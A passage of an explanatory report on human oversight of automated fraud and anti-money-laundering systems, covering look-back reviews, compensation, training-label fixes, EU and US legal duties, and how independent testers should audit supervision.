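If 5% of the 5,600 wires now raise an alert, that adds 280 cases. Assuming one wire per alert, analysts have 680 cases to examine, which takes about 600 hours and costs $27,200. All 680 should bypass automated triage, because nobody has yet shown that its scores are right for these wires. The analysts should see the restored records but not the earlier decisions.

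The second round of decisions will contain mistakes too. If analysts catch 80% of unreported cases and find 34, about eight more probably remain among the 642 they dismissed. A second independent review of those 642 would cost about $25,700 and find six or seven of the eight, at roughly $3,800 per case found. Since a missed case costs $10,000, the review is worth doing.

Analysts should begin with accounts that still hold the money and with customers who are still sending wires. The bank should file each report as soon as it decides one is needed, instead of holding them all until the end of the look-back. The usual 30-day deadline still applies, and information can be lost during a delay, as happened when UBS could no longer name the sender of a wire.

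### Repaying people

When the errors are false accusations or withheld payments, the bank has to compensate the people affected rather than file reports. In 2022 US regulators acted against Bank of America because its fraud filters had wrongly cut off people's unemployment benefits during the pandemic. According to Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million*, customers were to get back the money the filters had denied them, plus a payment for the harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen. Those who thought this was too little could ask for a formal review.

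The organisation should use its own records to find the people affected. If it waits for claims, it will mostly repay those who already suspected a mistake, and Michigan's review showed that many wrong findings can go unappealed. It should also correct each part of a decision separately. Many of the people Michigan cleared of fraud had still received money they were not due, so the state had to withdraw the accusation and penalty even where some of the debt remained.

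### Copies and training labels

After the bank corrects a decision, the original error can remain in other records and in later decisions. Analysts relied on the closure of the furniture shop's alert when they closed a second alert in July, so the bank has to decide the July alert again. It should also search for the claim "wire to a supplier" in customer files and in any notes that an agent carries from case to case.

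Wrong records are harder to correct once copies have left the bank. The bank may have reported a wrong debt to a debt collector or credit agency, or shared a mistaken suspicion with another company in the same group. It should send each recipient a correction and ask for confirmation that the old entry has been replaced, because unconfirmed copies may still be in use. Corrections about suspicious activity need particular care because the bank must not reveal to the customer that a report exists.

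The bank needs to correct the wrong labels in the training data and restore the missing countries. Of the 396 closed alerts in the look-back, those that proved reportable become examples of suspicious activity, and those that analysts confirmed as harmless keep their label. If the bank corrected only the labels, the next model might learn to treat a blank country as a sign of crime, even though a faulty feed caused the blanks.

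The corrected cases are a tiny share of a year's 200,000 alerts, so retraining on them may barely change the model. The bank should keep some of the corrected wire cases out of training and, before using the new version, count how many of them the old and new models each get right. Until the new model does clearly better, people should keep reviewing alerts about such wires.

The bank can then test the scope by randomly sampling 300 wires from outside it, including some from before 3 March and some that staff did not enter at a branch. If none has lost its country, up to about 1% of the wires outside the scope could still be affected. If any has, the bank has the wrong period or an incomplete account of the cause, and it must widen the look-back.

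## Legal duties and independent testing of supervision

Even after the bank has repaired the feed and finished its look-back, a regulator may ask whether the bank's supervision meets legal requirements. The answer depends partly on whom a mistake harms. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act mainly protect people whom a system wrongly flags or refuses, while anti-money-laundering law mainly concerns the cases a bank misses. None of the rules below sets a minimum catch rate or review time per case, so an organisation can formally comply even if its supervision finds few errors.

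### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. Its rules on supervision cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | The exact fields to log |
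| 14 | The design lets people understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it | How many errors people must catch |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | How to trace a fault that began years ago |
| 26 | The deployer gives oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitors the system and keeps its own logs for at least six months | How to prove that these people are effective |
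| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it | Incidents that nobody notices |

Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong prompts.

Six months of logs would have been enough to trace the furniture shop's alert from May to September, but not to trace an error as old as the UBS customer's outdated risk rating. Other laws can require longer storage. Since March 2025, the US has required organisations to keep sanctions records for ten years instead of five, according to the advisory firm BDO (2026).

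Under Article 73, serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Software that wrongly stopped thousands of benefit payments could qualify, but a missed money-laundering case fits the definition poorly.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits or scoring credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the start date of Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027.

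Systems already on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An insurer could therefore keep using an old pricing model indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to every deployer, whatever the level of risk. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 it has required them only to take measures that support AI literacy, and it expressly does not oblige employers to guarantee any individual's level.

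### Fraud tools outside the high-risk list

Many compliance systems will never have to meet the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published for comment in May, would classify common tools as follows.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits | Yes | A flag can delay or stop the benefit |
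| Detects fraud in loan applications | No, if that is its main purpose | The Act makes an exception for financial fraud |
| Monitors transactions for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | Other EU laws cover this work |
| Checks health insurance claims | No | The list covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims |

The benefits tool counts as high-risk even if a case handler examines every flag, so an agency cannot avoid the high-risk duties by adding a reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

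The Act may not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, because its definition of AI is not meant to include such software. It probably would not cover the income averaging in Michigan and Australia, even though the averaging led to false accusations against many thousands of people.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will partly fill this gap for banks from 10 July 2027. It requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automated processing to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse an occasional transaction, or change how closely it checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The requirement does not cover closing an alert, so a bank could still leave that to software.

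### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

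A company could try to avoid this article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice made that riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a person's probability of repaying a loan, and a bank had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have had to explain the score, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

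The Court did not say how much influence is too much, and a low override rate cannot settle the question. A bank has better evidence if it saves analysts' first judgements and can show that those judgements sometimes change the outcome.

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper describing many common assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions as too optimistic. The paper is non-binding guidance, but an organisation that relies on reviewers will find it harder to argue that it was unaware of the problem.

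The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided people can obtain information, get human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

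The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Rules for banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks manage model risk, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew their 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

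The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusual activities. Community Federal had about $866 million.

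The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. In the furniture shop's case, it would cover the triage model but not the rule that raised the alert or the agent that recommended closing it. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools.

Two of its principles apply well to all three. "Effective challenge" means that experts examine a model critically and have the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. Merrill Lynch, by contrast, tested its threshold for years without changing it. "Outcomes analysis" means comparing a model's outputs with what happened, which for closed alerts requires below-threshold sampling.

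Anti-money-laundering law already requires banks to have their programmes tested independently. FinCEN proposed new programme rules on 7 April 2026 and accepted comments until 9 June. FinCEN (2026) says the proposal would let institutions focus on higher-risk areas. As of 26 October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals. BDO expects banks to have about 12 months to comply after FinCEN issues a final version, which would keep the independent testing requirement.

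Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) explains the main change in enforcement, which is that the proposal distinguishes between establishing a programme and maintaining it. Once a bank has established a programme, regulators could act on poor maintenance only if the failure is "significant or systemic". Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal in July, with a similar enforcement standard but no notice period.

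It is unclear how this standard would apply to an unnoticed failure. Morrison Foerster contrasts systemic failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, but a country field that disappears from every branch wire is both technical and systemic. A bank that discovered the fault could argue that it was technical, while a regulator could argue that it was systemic. The outcome would probably depend on the size of the effect, so the bank would need to have measured it.

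Part 504, a New York State regulation in force since 2017, is more specific and also covers systems that use fixed rules. Banks that the state supervises must identify all the data sources for their monitoring system, check that the data arrive complete and accurate, and test the system from end to end before and after they introduce it. The board or a senior officer must confirm compliance every year.

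### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban solely automated decisions, some emphasise staff discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the employee who reviews it, without having to show that the algorithm is suitable.

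Experiments on reviewers support the first part of the argument well, but the results vary too much to show that oversight never works. For example, call screeners at a US child-welfare agency overrode many of the wrong scores they saw. The evidence does justify shifting the burden of proof, so that an agency must show that its reviewers catch errors instead of assuming that they do.

The second part is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised human review. Agencies also adopt flawed systems without that promise. Michigan, for example, made more than 40,000 fraud findings by computer alone. Removing the duty to provide a reviewer would not have protected the people accused, and even a weak review lets a claimant show a payslip to a person.

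Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it. First, the agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. Then the public must be able to review this justification, and a democratic process must approve it.

In Michigan, a trial on a few hundred claimants with known weekly wages would probably have revealed the averaging error before the state accused anyone. A written justification might also have helped in Australia, because the government would have had to defend averaging against its own lawyers' advice.

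A bank cannot copy the second stage exactly, because publishing its thresholds would help criminals stay below them and a private company has no voters to consult. It could instead submit the evidence in confidence to its regulator or an independent tester. Approval should also expire, because thresholds can become unsuitable as a business changes, as Community Federal's did. Article 27 of the AI Act partly matches Green's proposal. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effects on people's rights, describe the planned oversight and notify an authority, but they will not need the authority's approval.

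In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the command to close a valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed, and operators took much of the blame for misunderstanding the situation. An analyst who dismisses a wire transfer because the data feed dropped its destination country could be blamed in a similar way.

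Regulators penalised the companies in the bank cases described earlier, and they sometimes penalise senior managers too. In 2020 FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 over failures that included the caps on alerts. But public penalties do not show whom a bank disciplines or dismisses internally, so they cannot rule out the pattern Elish describes.

Reviewers can still be responsible under her argument. An analyst who had the right records, enough time and the authority to escalate should answer for ignoring them. The audit trail helps to distinguish this analyst from one who lacked them if it records what the screen showed and how many minutes the analyst had. Without such a record, the analyst's name on the closure may be the only evidence of who was responsible.

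### What an outside tester should demand

A tester should choose the cases to check and draw them from the source systems. At the UBS brokerage, more than 5% of foreign currency wires in a one-month sample never reached the monitoring software. A tester who drew 60 of that month's wires at random from the payment system and looked for each one in the monitoring software would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. A sample drawn from the monitoring software would have revealed none, because it held only wires that had arrived.

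The tester therefore needs access to the payment system, the monitoring software and the full list of closed alerts. Small samples are another common weakness. At the invented bank, where 0.5% of automatic closures are wrong, a sample of 25 automatic closures would contain no errors 88% of the time. About 2.2% of the analysts' dismissals are wrong, and a sample of 25 dismissals would contain no errors 58% of the time. Even when a sample includes a wrong dismissal, the auditor could pass it if the audit only checks that the analyst completed each required step.

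An outsider should use new seeded cases to test the reviewers. At $40 each, examining 600 closed alerts and 100 seeded cases would cost about $28,000, or 3.5% of the hypothetical bank's annual spending on alert review. The tester's fee and the cost of preparing the cases would be extra.

A yearly test can miss a fault that starts the week after the test. If faults begin at random times, each one lasts six months on average before the next test, unless the bank finds it first. The tester should therefore also test the bank's alarms. In a copy of the system, the tester can remove the country from 50 wire transfers or hold back part of a file, send any resulting warning to the staff on duty, and time their response. The tester should also trace several old reports of suspected faults to the decisions that resolved them.

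Only a test with a known answer, or a fresh examination of real cases, can show whether supervision finds errors. Policies, training records, organisation charts and a supplier's validation report show only that someone has planned the supervision, and a record that analysts signed off every alert does not show that they examined the alerts. The tester still needs these documents, for example to find out what threshold was approved before checking whether the software applies it.

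### How audits have missed faults

Auditors can miss faults when they examine the description of a system instead of the system itself. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined Standard Chartered $300 million after an outside monitor found that errors in the bank's transaction monitoring rules had let potentially high-risk transactions through. The regulator said the bank had not adequately tested the system before or after introducing it, and had not adequately audited it.

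A review of the rules can also miss a fault in how the software labels data. In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported that software at the bank NatWest had recorded some cash deposits as cheques, which carry a lower risk of laundering. A tester who read the cash rules would have found nothing wrong with them, but could have seen some deposits arrive as cheques by following ten cash deposits from the counter to the monitoring software.

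An auditor can also answer too narrow a question. In April 2017 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt and concluded that its debt calculations were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. But the main problem was the legality of averaging income. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation. A tester should therefore ask for all legal advice on the method, including drafts, and interview the people who wrote it.

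Clients sometimes influence a report before it reaches the regulator. In 2014 the consultancy PwC agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case with New York's regulator, which found that PwC had softened a report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ at the bank's request. PwC had removed a warning about the bank's practice of stripping information from wire transfers involving sanctioned countries. The tester can make such influence harder by sending the first draft to the board and the regulator at the same time as to management, and by listing every change management requests.

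An audit helps only if the bank acts on its findings. The US Department of Justice found that TD Bank's internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. The bank still left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, and it pleaded guilty to related charges in October 2024. An outside tester should therefore begin by reading earlier audit reports and checking which findings remain unresolved.

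### Questions for the organisation

These questions are for the people who run the system. An answer passes only if the tester can confirm it from the records.

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which transactions does the software never see? | A list of known gaps and yesterday's record counts | "It monitors everything" |
| How many automatic closures were wrong last quarter? | An estimate with a range, from a random sample | "The model is 99% accurate" |
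| What share of errors do reviewers catch? | Catch rates by type of error, with the number of test cases | "A person reviews every alert" |
| Who set the threshold, and when does that decision expire? | A name, a reason and a date | "The supplier set it" |
| What was the last fault that staff reported, and what changed? | The case, the cause and the number of decisions corrected | "We have never had one" |
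| Who could stop the system tonight? | A name, and the time it took in the last drill | "There is a procedure" |
| Which findings of the last audit did you reject? | A list with reasons, which the board has seen | "The report was clean" |
| Which legal duties cover each part of the system? | A written answer for every part, including fixed rules and agents | "A human makes the final decision, so none apply" |
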